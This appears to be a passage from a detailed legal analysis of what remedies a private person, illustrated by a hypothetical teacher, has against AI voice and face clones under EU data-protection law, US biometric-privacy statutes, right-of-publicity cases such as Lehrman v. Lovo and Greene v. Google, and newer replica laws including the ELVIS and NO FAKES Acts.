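The decision helps the teacher in two ways. A licence to reuse the school's video, including a Creative Commons licence, would not settle whether the stranger could alter her in it. A small "made with AI" label might not protect him either, even though the EU AI Act now has a separate labelling duty for deepfakes. The teacher's claim is also stronger than Mentana's in one respect, because she is a private person and the stranger has no obvious satirical point to make.

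But the decision does not make every unauthorised deepfake unlawful. The Garante's staff had at first also accused R.T.I. of lacking a legal basis under Article 6, but the final findings, as reported, include only Articles 5 and 25. A clip with a prominent label throughout, or one too absurd to believe, might have been lawful without Mentana's agreement. The decision also doesn't bind other national authorities, though they may find it persuasive.

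### The platform that carries the clip

The Court of Justice limited platforms' long-standing argument that they merely host what users post in a case about a Romanian classified-advertising site. In August 2018 an anonymous user posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU clarifies responsibilities of online marketplace operators*, but other websites had already copied it. She won at first instance and lost on appeal before the case went to the Court of Justice.

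In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the CJEU held that Russmedia, which operates an online marketplace, is responsible for personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publication, it must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. EU law's liability exemption for hosting companies did not release Russmedia from these duties.

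A broad reading would help the teacher if the fake showed her describing her sex life, her health or her political views. The Court treated the contents of the Romanian advertisement as sensitive even though they were false. But a fake in which she only insults her pupils might contain no sensitive data. It is also unclear whether the ruling reaches social networks, which carry far more posts than a classified-advertising site and can't easily check each one. LexBlog argues for caution because the case involved a marketplace, a severe breach of privacy and sensitive data.

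Large platforms also have duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), final since September, the largest platforms must manage systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and threats to privacy. The most useful part of the law for the teacher is the requirement that platforms give people a way to report illegal content, because a report is likely to get the clip removed sooner than a regulator's decision would.

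### What the teacher can do

She can ask the platform to erase the clip and the host to erase her voice sample, the embedding and any stored outputs. Each normally has a month to respond and can take two more in complex cases. If a controller relies on legitimate interests, she can also object to the processing, and it must stop unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests and rights. These rights work reasonably well for files the controller can find, but badly for trained models, because developers can't easily remove one person's contribution. They also do little about copies that other people have saved. Russmedia acted within an hour, for example, but the woman's photographs stayed online elsewhere.

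If a controller refuses, she can complain to the Garante for free and without a lawyer, but how quickly it will act is uncertain. The Garante took about two months to restrict Clothoff, in a case involving fake nudes and children. Mentana's case took almost sixteen months from the first request for information to the decision, though he is one of Italy's best-known journalists and the broadcaster was easy to find. A private person's complaint about one fake clip would also compete with many others for attention. In 2025 the Garante answered 4,288 complaints and 145,846 less formal reports, and took 506 corrective or punitive measures.

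The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of the three Italian actions on fakes included a fine. In November 2024 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, but the Court of Rome upheld the company's appeal in March 2026, according to a notice on the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). PPC Land reports that the court decided on jurisdictional grounds and did not rule on OpenAI's conduct.

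The Garante can't award compensation, so she would have to sue for it. The GDPR covers distress as well as financial loss, and the Court of Justice held in 2023 that the harm doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. She does have to prove that the breach caused her some harm. Angry messages from parents or a suspension from work would be good evidence. Without it, she might not recover enough to justify the cost of suing. In a 2024 case about scraped Facebook profiles, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for mere loss of control over data.

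All of this is easier if she knows who the stranger is. The GDPR entitles her to a copy of her own data from the platform, but it doesn't oblige the platform to name the user who posted the clip. She could pursue the platform and the host without him if she can work out which service he used, but she may not be able to tell that from the finished clip.

Criminal law may do more to identify the stranger. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 made it a crime to spread manipulated content of a person without their consent, with a penalty of one to five years in prison, according to Creatori di Futuro's *Deepfake al voto*. Prosecutors can demand account records that the teacher can't. But criminal trials are too slow to counter a fake during an election campaign, according to the same article. A school rumour spreads at least as fast as a campaign fake. If the stranger used a false name and hid his internet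 connection, prosecutors may not find him either.

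## Do biometric-privacy laws in the United States cover cloning?

Illinois has the strongest biometric-privacy law in the United States, and it probably covers a company that measures someone's voice to clone it, though courts have not settled this. The law protects a "voiceprint" without defining one, and companies argue that data they never use to identify anybody is not a voiceprint. The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, so the teacher's protection depends heavily on where she lives. If she worked in Chicago instead of Milan, she could sue the company herself and claim a fixed sum without proving harm.

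### The Illinois statute

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA) in 2008, when companies were testing finger-scan payments in the state's grocery stores and school cafeterias. Lawmakers reasoned that people can replace a Social Security number but not a fingerprint. BIPA defines "biometric identifiers" as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also covers "biometric information", meaning information based on one of these identifiers and used to identify a person.

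Under the law, photographs are not biometric identifiers, and information derived from them is not biometric information. A cloning service could therefore argue that the law doesn't cover anything it computes from a frame of the teacher's video. Federal courts have mostly rejected this argument since a 2017 ruling against Google, because a scan of face geometry is itself a listed biometric identifier, whether software makes it from a live face or a picture.

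Before a company obtains a biometric identifier, BIPA requires it to tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long. The company must also get a written release, which can be an electronic signature. It must publish a policy for destroying the data when it no longer needs the data or within three years of its last dealings with the person, whichever comes first. BIPA also bans selling or otherwise profiting from the data, even if the person agrees. Read literally, this could stop a cloning service from charging a willing customer. Some courts have read the ban more narrowly, as covering companies that trade the data or sell a product with the data built into it.

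These duties apply to private individuals as well as companies, but not to state or local government agencies, so a public school is exempt. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that they don't have to show any injury beyond the violation itself. A successful plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if it is larger, plus legal fees.

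In 2023 the same court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, the hamburger chain sued over its employees' fingerprints, estimated that it faced $17 billion in damages. The legislature changed the rule in August 2024, so a person can now recover only once for repeated collection of the same identifier by the same method, and only once per recipient for repeated disclosure. If the stranger had a service clone the teacher from the same clip fifty times, the teacher would have one claim for the collection.

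### Texas and Washington

Texas also protects voiceprints, according to *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), which the Chicago law firm Loevy & Loevy filed in one of the lawsuits discussed below. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 and Google paid $1.375 billion in 2025, but none of that money compensates the people whose data the companies took.

Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company can't treat a recording's presence on the internet as consent unless the person recorded made it public themselves. But the law weakens the teacher's protection overall, because it exempts biometric data used to develop or offer AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A service that only generates speech would probably qualify for the exemption.

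Washington's 2017 biometric law also leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and it excludes data generated from photographs, video or audio recordings, so it would not cover a clone made from a school video. The state's 2023 health-privacy law is more promising because its definition of biometric data includes voice recordings from which software can extract an identifying template, and because individuals can sue. But they have to show an injury to their business or property, so the teacher might need to have lost pay.

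### Is it a voiceprint if nobody uses it to identify her?

Voiceprint claims are easiest when a company uses voices to check who people are. Whole Foods paid $300,000 in 2023 to settle a claim by 330 warehouse workers whose identities it had verified by voice. A cloning service instead computes a speaker embedding to control how the output sounds, so its lawyers would say that it never made a voiceprint.

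The leading decision on this question, *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), is about faces. A man who did not use Facebook sued because Meta had computed "face signatures" from photographs his friends uploaded. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Meta because the signatures could not identify anyone. But it also endorsed an earlier ruling that BIPA applies to a face scan that could identify a person, even if the company never uses it that way. Ferrero (2025), in *Identifiable to Whom?*, ranks *Zellmer* as the most significant of several wins for companies in 2023 and 2024, after a decade in which BIPA had strongly favoured plaintiffs.

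*Delgado v. Meta* applies the same test to voices. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, sued in a federal court in California in August 2023. She had dictated messages, sent voice recordings and made calls through Facebook Messenger, and she alleged that Meta had made a voiceprint of her without notice or a written release. Meta's terms of service specified California law, but Judge Susan Illston applied Illinois law because Illinois had a materially greater interest in the outcome, Courthouse News reported.

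Before the decisive ruling, the two sides disputed what evidence Meta had to produce. Meta wanted to disclose only technology that it had "set up" to analyse the voices of Illinois users. In a January 2025 order, Judge Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California required Meta to answer more broadly, because whether the data could identify a person was a fundamental issue in the case.

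In May 2026, Judge Illston refused Meta summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. Meta argued that BIPA doesn't cover "mere voice recordings" and that it had never used Delgado's recordings to identify her. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Illston held that the important question was whether Meta could have done so. Delgado had evidence that it could, by linking recordings to accounts and by probabilistic matching. Illston also rejected the argument that a voiceprint exists only if the speaker has formally enrolled a sample. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) explains that she found a disputed question of fact. She did not find that Meta had made voiceprints or broken the law.

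Meta asked to appeal immediately, objecting that the ruling could treat a recording as a voiceprint merely because its holder has the technology to convert it into something else. The objection is serious because speaker-recognition software is free and anyone with an audio file could run it. Illston expressly declined to define the line between a recording and a voiceprint. She refused the immediate appeal in July, holding that *Zellmer* had already supplied the legal standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

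A service that computes a speaker embedding can't raise Meta's objection, because it has already converted the recording into numbers that software could match against another recording of the teacher. Those numbers look like a voiceprint under the "could identify" test.

The service's better defence is that it doesn't know who the speaker is. Meta has Delgado's name and account, while a host may have only an unlabelled clip. *Zellmer* offers some support, since that plaintiff had no account either. But he lost because the signatures could not identify a person, and a speaker embedding can. Amazon also tried this defence, calling one plaintiff a "total stranger" who had never enrolled in the Alexa assistant's Voice ID. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed* reports that the judge let the claim go forward, ruling only on the plaintiffs'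 allegations, before any evidence.

It is less clear whether a cloning service scans "face geometry". Older face-recognition systems measured distances between features, while a network such as ArcFace learns what to measure. In litigation against Facebook, a judge said the question was for the jury. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024), a note on a failed suit over an automated pornography filter on X, describes the question as still open. The teacher's claim for her voice is therefore somewhat stronger than her claim for her face.

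### Nine lawsuits over public recordings

*Delgado* is about recordings that a user gave to Meta. In May 2026, Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions over recordings that anyone could find online. *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) lists the defendants as Google and its parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin, a television journalist for five decades, and Yohance Lacour, whose podcast won a Pulitzer Prize.

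The plaintiffs allege that the companies trained voice models on their broadcasts, podcasts and audiobooks and extracted their voiceprints without notice or consent. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) sets out the case against Google most fully. Google stated in 2024 that it had trained a speech model on "hundreds of thousands of hours of speech data", but did not name the sources. Marin's recordings are in public archives under her name and are the kind of long, clean, single-speaker audio that developers want. The plaintiffs infer from this that Google used them. They plead this "on information and belief", meaning they suspect it but can't yet prove it, since only Google has the records.

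They also allege that the models' parameters now contain the voiceprints, which is harder to establish. Their best evidence comes from Google's cloning product, which makes a "voice cloning key" from ten seconds of audio. That key represents one person and is made to reproduce her voice, whereas a general speech model trained on thousands of people may hold nothing that specific about any of them.

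The plaintiffs say the companies sought consent from some speakers but not others. Google asks customers to record a consent statement before it clones their voices, and ElevenLabs, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), built a consent process for celebrities but not for the working professionals whose voices trained its models. If true, this would help show that any violation was reckless, which raises the damages from $1,000 to $5,000. The plaintiffs want a separate award for each of five BIPA duties, or up to $25,000 a person, and an order to destroy the models or retrain them without the data. Even the lowest award can produce a large total across a class. In a case over Apple's assistant Siri, Mondaq's *Illinois State Court Grants Certification of BIPA Class* mentions more than 13 million Apple IDs with Illinois billing addresses and a device able to run Siri.

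Google and Meta moved to dismiss the cases against them in late July, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Kaamel, a compliance company, summarises their arguments in *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?* Both companies argue that the plaintiffs offer no facts showing that their recordings were used in training. Google adds that a model's ability to produce natural speech doesn't show that it made anyone's voiceprint, and that nobody claims its AI voices sound like the plaintiffs.

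Google's argument about recognisable voices seems weaker, because BIPA regulates collecting a voiceprint, whatever the company later does with it. The objection about missing facts is more dangerous to the plaintiffs because, if a judge accepts it, the cases could end before anyone inspects the training data.

In *Kogon*, a related case that musicians brought in March over Google's music generator, Google (2026) also argued in its June motion that the musicians had licensed their recordings to it by uploading them to YouTube. Authorisation can defeat a claim of this kind. In September, Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, reported that a plaintiff in a separate Californian case had lost for that reason. But the journalists say that other people uploaded many of their recordings, and that an uploader can't sign away a speaker's rights.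 A general licence to use a video also looks quite different from the specific written notice that BIPA requires.

The allegations were still unproven on 20 October 2026, according to Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data*, and there were no reports of a ruling on either motion by early December. *Delgado* doesn't bind the Chicago judges, and Delgado could point to recordings she had sent to Meta herself.

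### The teacher in Chicago

Her best claim is against the service that processed her clip, because it measured her voice without telling her or getting a release. If the service also charged him, she could argue that it profited from her voiceprint. A consent check that compares voices would strengthen her case, but the service could still be liable without one, because the test is whether the embedding could identify her. BIPA therefore gives services less reason to avoid such checks than European law does.

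The host has two more possible defenses. If it uses a model like VALL-E, which needs no separate speaker embedding, she would have to argue that the audio codes are themselves a voiceprint, a much less certain claim. The host might also be outside Illinois. Illinois statutes like this one generally apply only to conduct that took place "primarily and substantially" in the state. The stranger and the computers may be elsewhere, but she could reply that she lives in Illinois, recorded the video there and suffered the harm there. The plaintiffs suing Google face the same difficulty and make much the same argument.

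A claim against the developer that trained the model would be much harder. She would need to show that a 40-second school video was among its millions of recordings, and she has less evidence than Marin, whose many broadcasts are in public archives. Her best evidence might be how the developer prepared its data. Some developers, such as the makers of Alania-2, sort their recordings by voice, which involves deciding which recordings come from the same person. A developer that did this to recordings from Illinois would struggle to argue that its data couldn't identify a speaker.

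BIPA has no household exemption, so the stranger himself could be liable if he ran an open-weight model at home and his computer made the embedding. If he used an online service, he probably held only a recording and the finished clip, not a voiceprint. Posting that clip hurt her most, but BIPA gives her no claim against him for it unless a court treats the audio itself as a voiceprint.

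## Does the right of publicity cover a cloned voice?

Judges in New York and California have each let a lawsuit over AI copies of people's voices go ahead under the right of publicity, which controls the commercial use of a person's identity. Neither case has reached a verdict. The right helps a performer whose voice a company sells, and it could help the teacher if somebody used a clone of her voice in an advertisement. It offers her much less protection against a stranger who posts a fake without making money from it.

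### From privacy to publicity

The right of publicity grew out of a complaint by a young woman who was not famous. A flour company had put Abigail Roberson's portrait on 25,000 advertising posters without asking her, and in 1902 New York's highest court ruled that she had no claim. The ruling outraged many people, and the next year the legislature passed what are now sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, which forbid anyone to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The legislature added voices in 1995.

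The idea that a person's identity is valuable came later. In 1953 a federal appeals court recognised a separate "right of publicity" in a dispute between two chewing-gum makers over photographs of baseball players. The judges reasoned that famous people object less to appearing in advertisements than to not being paid for it.

Most states now recognise some mixture of the two ideas, and the mixture determines whether someone who isn't famous has a claim. New York has only a statute, under which a plaintiff must show that the defendant used her name, picture or voice in New York, for advertising or trade, without her written consent. California has both a right developed by judges and a statute, which sets a minimum award of $750. Ohio protects a voice only if it has commercial value, which would probably exclude a teacher who has never sold hers.

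### Two singers and their imitators

The rule on imitated voices comes from California. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency had a licence for the song, so it hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like the record as she could. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988) a federal appeals court held that an advertiser commits a wrong under California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

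Tom Waits, a singer with a famously rough voice, refused on principle to make commercials. Frito-Lay's agency hired a man who had performed Waits's songs for years to imitate him in a radio advertisement for Doritos. The jury in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation, including $100,000 for the fee he could have charged and $200,000 for injury to his feelings. It also awarded him $2 million in punitive damages. In 1992 the appeals court upheld those awards and approved the trial judge's definition of a widely known voice as one that many people know across a relatively large area.

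Both cases involved well-known singers, partly because the judges did not want to outlaw every imitation and partly because advertisers had no reason to pay a skilled performer to copy an unknown voice. Now a company might clone an unknown voice just because it sounds pleasant.

Midler won only under the judge-made right. The court read the word "voice" in California's statute as meaning the person's own voice, so the statute did not cover another singer's performance. It is unclear whether a clone would count as the person's own voice. Its sounds are new, as an imitator's are, but the software derives them from a recording of the real person.

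### Two voice actors and Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are working voice actors in New York, not celebrities. In 2019 and 2020 they each sold recordings to a pseudonymous buyer on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. Sage received $400 and Lehrman $1,200. Both asked beforehand how the buyer would use the recordings. Sage's buyer said they were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company. Lehrman's buyer promised to use his only for academic research.

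The buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs by subscription. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast whose artificial narrator sounded just like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was offering clones of him as "Kyle Snow" and of Sage as "Sally Coleman". Lovo told their lawyers that it had made both voices from the Fiverr recordings, with full permission.

The actors sued in May 2024. On 10 July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan decided which claims could continue. A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, as Oetken (2025) explained in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* The decision therefore settles which claims fit such facts, but Lovo could still have disputed the facts at a trial.

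Most of the copyright claims failed. American copyright law protects the actual sounds of a recording but expressly permits new recordings that imitate them, however closely. A clone reading a new script makes new sounds. The actors were in effect asking for copyright in their voices, which Oetken considered too abstract to protect. He left open what would happen if a clone regenerated a protected recording exactly, including the words.

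One copyright claim went forward, because Lovo had played part of Sage's real recording in a pitch to investors. The judge dismissed the claim that Lovo infringed copyright by training its model on the recordings, but only because the actors had not explained what training involves, and he let them amend it. Training is the more promising target for a copyright claim, since a developer normally has to copy recordings to train a model, though the developer may argue that the copying is fair use.

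The actors also relied on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which celebrities have used against false endorsements. Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark and that the speaker need not be a celebrity. But a trademark identifies the source of a product, and Lehrman and Sage sell the voice itself. He compared them with the daughters of the baseball player Babe Ruth, who lost a case over photographs of their father in a calendar because the pictures were the calendar's content and did not indicate who had made it. He also worried that, on the actors' theory, Lehrman could sue a newcomer who naturally sounds like him, because trademark law does not require intent to copy.

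The claim under sections 50 and 51 survived. Lovo mainly argued that New York had passed a separate provision on digital replicas of dead performers, so the older sections could not cover replicas of living people. Oetken replied that the legislature had no need to mention the living. New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait", in the actress Lindsay Lohan's case over a video-game character, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. He wrote that excluding clones would let companies take people's identities without restraint, and that a clone might be worse than a picture because it is "capable of saying anything, forever".

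Giving the clones invented names did not help Lovo either, because people in the industry recognised the voices. The deadline was more of a problem for the actors, because a claim under section 51 expires one year after the first publication and Lovo had published some of the material years earlier. Oetken let the claim continue because the software kept producing new clips in the actors' voices, and each new publication may restart the year.

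He also allowed a claim for breach of contract and one for misleading Lovo's customers about their rights to use the voices. In the commentary *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, law professor Tushnet (2025) treated the case partly as a reminder to sign proper contracts with non-employees. That advice protects performers who deal with a cloning company, but the teacher never dealt with one.

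The ruling may never lead to a trial. The actors rewrote their training claim, and in September 2025 Lovo filed a *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), asking the judge to reject it again. Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells the company's assets to pay its creditors. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken paused the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on the motion. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, so the actors might receive little even if they won completely, especially if they had to share the money with a class of other performers.

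### A radio host and Google

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition* on National Public Radio for years, so his voice is much closer to the kind that *Midler* protects. His difficulty is proving that anyone copied it. In autumn 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a former colleague emailed him to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google. The colleague had heard the male host in NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns a user's documents into a podcast with AI presenters.

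Greene filed his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), in a Californian state court on 23 January. He alleges that Google used his recordings to develop the product and that, whatever technique it used, it deliberately made the host sound like him. He claims under both California's statute and its judge-made right, so he may not need to settle whether a clone is a "voice" or an imitation. Newser's *Radio Host Alleges Google's AI Podcast Voice Mimics Him* adds the complaint that users can make the host express views Greene would reject, which has little to do with lost fees.

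Google denies copying Greene and says it based the NotebookLM voice on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. Greene's lawsuit cites a forensic analysis that gave 53–60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on his recordings, which is weak support for such a specific claim. Friends recognised him in the voice, but that is not decisive either, because listeners in Tang and Groh's experiment sometimes mistook one real person for another.

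If Google did hire an actor, the case depends mainly on what it asked him to do. Telling him to sound like Greene would closely resemble the instruction to Midler's backing singer. If he simply sounds like Greene, he has as much right to his own voice as Greene has to his, and Greene would probably lose. Google's records of how it chose and directed the actor therefore matter more than any similarity score.

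Google first tried to move the dispute into federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about copies of his broadcasts and that federal copyright law displaces such state claims. On 23 July 2026 Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent the case back to state court. In his order, *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), he reasoned that each of Greene's claims concerns the system's output, a voice like Greene's, and not the recordings that went into it. A recording can contain a whole performance but not a whole voice, because the speaker could always say something else.

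Google objected that *Midler* involved a human mimic. Breyer answered that the rule covers imitation by software as well as by people. But he noted that federal law would displace any claim based on the copying itself. Greene's state claims survived because copyright law does not cover imitation of a voice, the same gap that defeated Lehrman and Sage's claim over the clones' output.

Breyer decided only which court should hear the case. In October the California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that the complaint states no valid claim even if everything in it is true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Greene still has to prove that the voice is a copy of his.

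### An audiobook narrator in Beijing

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan, about $35,000, in compensation to a voice artist surnamed Yin, whose voice had been cloned. A media company that owned the copyright in her audiobooks had given the recordings to a software company, which used them to make a text-to-speech voice. The court held that ordinary listeners could recognise Yin in the AI voice, and that owning her recordings did not entitle the media company to license a copy of her voice.

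The decision rests on China's Civil Code, which protects a person's voice under its rules on portraits. Since 2021, those rules have not required the defendant to have a profit motive. In principle, a Chinese teacher could object to a non-commercial fake of their voice, but Yin's case was commercial and did not test this.

### The teacher in New York

A teacher in New York easily meets two of the four requirements. Section 50 protects "any living person", so she doesn't have to be famous, and she never gave written consent. If she and the parents who watch the clip live in New York, she can probably also show use in the state.

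The teacher has to be recognisable, but perhaps only to people who know her. In 1984 New York's highest court considered a cellulite treatment advertisement that showed a woman and her small daughter bathing, photographed from behind. The woman's husband had recognised them, and the court held that a jury could find them identifiable. Oetken drew on that case when he explained that the statute protects a person's identity. So it could be enough that parents and colleagues recognise her voice in the stranger's clip. Her claim would fail under the *Midler* rule, because few people outside the school know how she sounds.

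Her claim probably fails the commercial use requirement, because the stranger's clip advertises nothing and brings him no customers. If he had used her voice to sell a tutoring course, she would have a strong claim. The question would be closer if the account that carries the clip earned advertising revenue, but New York courts don't treat everything a publisher publishes as a use for trade just because it wants to make a profit. The legislature wrote the law to address posters like Roberson's, and courts have kept it narrow partly to avoid conflict with free speech.

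For the same reason, the statute doesn't apply to news or matters of public interest. That exception would protect a genuine recording of a teacher insulting her pupils much better than a fake one. In the 1960s the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn won a case in New York over a biography full of invented dialogue, because the court held that substantial fiction presented as fact was not protected reporting. The stranger also presented invented speech as real but, unlike Spahn's publisher, wasn't selling anything.

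An obvious parody has a better defence. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* describes a suit by Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris. A judge struck down a Californian law on election deepfakes as a result. That case tested a different kind of law and concerned a presidential candidate. Invented insults attributed to a private teacher and presented as real have a much weaker claim to protection.

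Even if she won, she would not recover much for the value of her voice. Sage's $400 is a rough guide to the price of a professional's short recording, and nobody was offering to buy the teacher's. New York lets a plaintiff recover for distress, and a jury can add punitive damages if the defendant acted knowingly. But section 51 sets no minimum award, so she would need evidence of real harm to justify paying a lawyer.

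She would also have to find the stranger. She could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make the platform identify the account holder, but New York judges generally expect a plausible claim first. Defamation would serve her better than a publicity claim, because it covers false statements that damage her reputation whether or not anyone profits, and a fake clip of her abusing children could cost her the job. Both claims expire a year after the clip first appears. Oetken found no basis in New York law for starting the section 51 time limit only when the victim discovers the use.

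Copyright might get the clip removed sooner. The school, or whoever filmed the video, probably owns its copyright. If the clip shows the frame the stranger took from the video, the owner can send the platform a copyright complaint. The cloned speech wouldn't support a complaint, and the teacher would depend on the owner to act for her.

### Does the toolmaker use her voice?

The cloning service is easier to find than the stranger and has more money, but the teacher would have to show that the service itself used her voice for trade. Lovo clearly did, because it chose the two actors, named their clones, featured the clones in its marketing and offered them to every subscriber. A service that clones whatever clip a customer uploads does none of this, and its employees may not know that the teacher exists.

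Her best argument is that the service earned money by producing speech in her voice. New York courts describe a trade use as one that would draw trade to the firm. The service could answer that customers come because it can clone anyone, and that her voice attracted nobody. That answer seems stronger, and a court would more likely say that the stranger used her voice and the service supplied the means. Her claim would be stronger if the service added her clone to a library for other customers. Oetken wrote that Lovo's subscribers could be liable alongside the company, but his case did not involve a voice that a subscriber had supplied. A developer that published an open-weight model would be even further removed, since it never handled her clip or charged the stranger.

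The platform has a separate defence under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, except in intellectual-property claims. Courts disagree about whether the right of publicity falls within that exception. In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre* (2023), a model's suit over pictures of her on shopping sites, a federal judge in Manhattan held that sections 50 and 51 protect privacy and so don't count as intellectual property. On that view, an unknown New Yorker, who can sue only under those sections, has no claim against the platform.

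## What would a new legal right in one's own voice and face add?

A new right could let people who aren't famous sue someone who publishes a clone of their voice or face without making money from it. Most replica laws passed so far don't let them do this, because legislators wrote those laws for performers, heirs of dead celebrities or victims of sexual images. Tennessee's law is an exception. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create such a right nationwide, but Senator Ted Cruz has blocked it twice, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

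The last two rows of the table are proposals, and the Danish row describes the 2025 draft.

| Law | Who it protects | What it restricts | Makers of cloning tools | Main remedies | After death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Everyone | Commercial use, and knowing publication without permission | Liable if the tool's main purpose is unauthorised copies | Court order, actual losses and profits | 10 years, longer if in commercial use |
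| California, AB 2602 | People hired for their work | Contract terms that let a replica replace them | Not covered | Term is unenforceable | Not covered |
| California, AB 1836 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | Replicas in films, shows and recordings | No separate rule | $10,000 or actual losses | 70 years |
| New York, dead performers | Performers who lived in the state when they died | Replicas in films, shows and musical performances | No separate rule | $2,000 or actual losses | 40 years |
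| U.S., TAKE IT DOWN Act | Anyone identifiable | Publishing intimate images, real or fake | Not covered | Prison, removal within 48 hours | Not addressed |
| U.S., NO FAKES bill | Everyone | Publishing a replica | Liable if the tool targets specific people | $5,000 to $750,000 a work | 10 years, renewable up to 70 |
| Denmark, draft | Everyone, including foreigners | Publishing a realistic imitation | Not covered | Removal and compensation | 50 years |

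### The laws already in force

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect in July 2024. It defines a voice as a sound that people can readily attribute to a particular person, whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. A clone therefore counts as the person's own voice under the act, a question that is still open under California's older publicity statute.

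The Act also forbids publishing a person's voice or likeness while knowing that she hasn't authorised it, whether or not the purpose is commercial. A teacher in Nashville would therefore have a claim against the stranger that a teacher in New York probably lacks. But the Act sets no minimum award, so she would have to prove the losses the clip caused her. It exempts news, criticism, satire and similar uses to the extent that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects them. Illinois amended its publicity law to cover the knowing distribution of unauthorised replicas from January 2025, which probably gives a teacher in Chicago the claim over the finished clip that the state's biometric law doesn't.

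California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, covers contract terms that let an employer use a replica for work the person would otherwise have done herself. Such a term is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity and neither a lawyer nor a union negotiated it for her. The law doesn't apply to the stranger, who has no contract with the teacher, but it could matter a great deal if her school wanted an AI copy of her to teach extra classes.

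AB 1836, passed in the same year, gives the heirs of dead celebrities control over replicas in films, shows and recordings. New York has a contract rule much like California's and, since 2021, a law on dead performers. That law at first let film companies avoid liability by attaching a conspicuous disclaimer, but in December 2025 the state changed it to require the heirs' consent. The heirs of a New York actor can now object to a replica of her in a film, but a living teacher in the state may have no publicity claim over a fake that isn't used to sell anything.

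The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 protects everyone, but only against intimate images. Knowingly publishing such an image of an identifiable person without her consent is a crime, whether a camera or an AI system made it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty, and the Act doesn't let victims sue. The Act covers pictures and video but not sound, so the 48-hour rule would not apply if the stranger cloned the teacher's voice reading an obscene story and posted only the audio.

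### What the NO FAKES Act would let her own

Fourteen U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026), known as the NO FAKES Act, on 20 May. According to the law firm Manatt's briefing, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), it is the fourth version in about three years. The Judiciary Committee revised the text before sending it to the full Senate.

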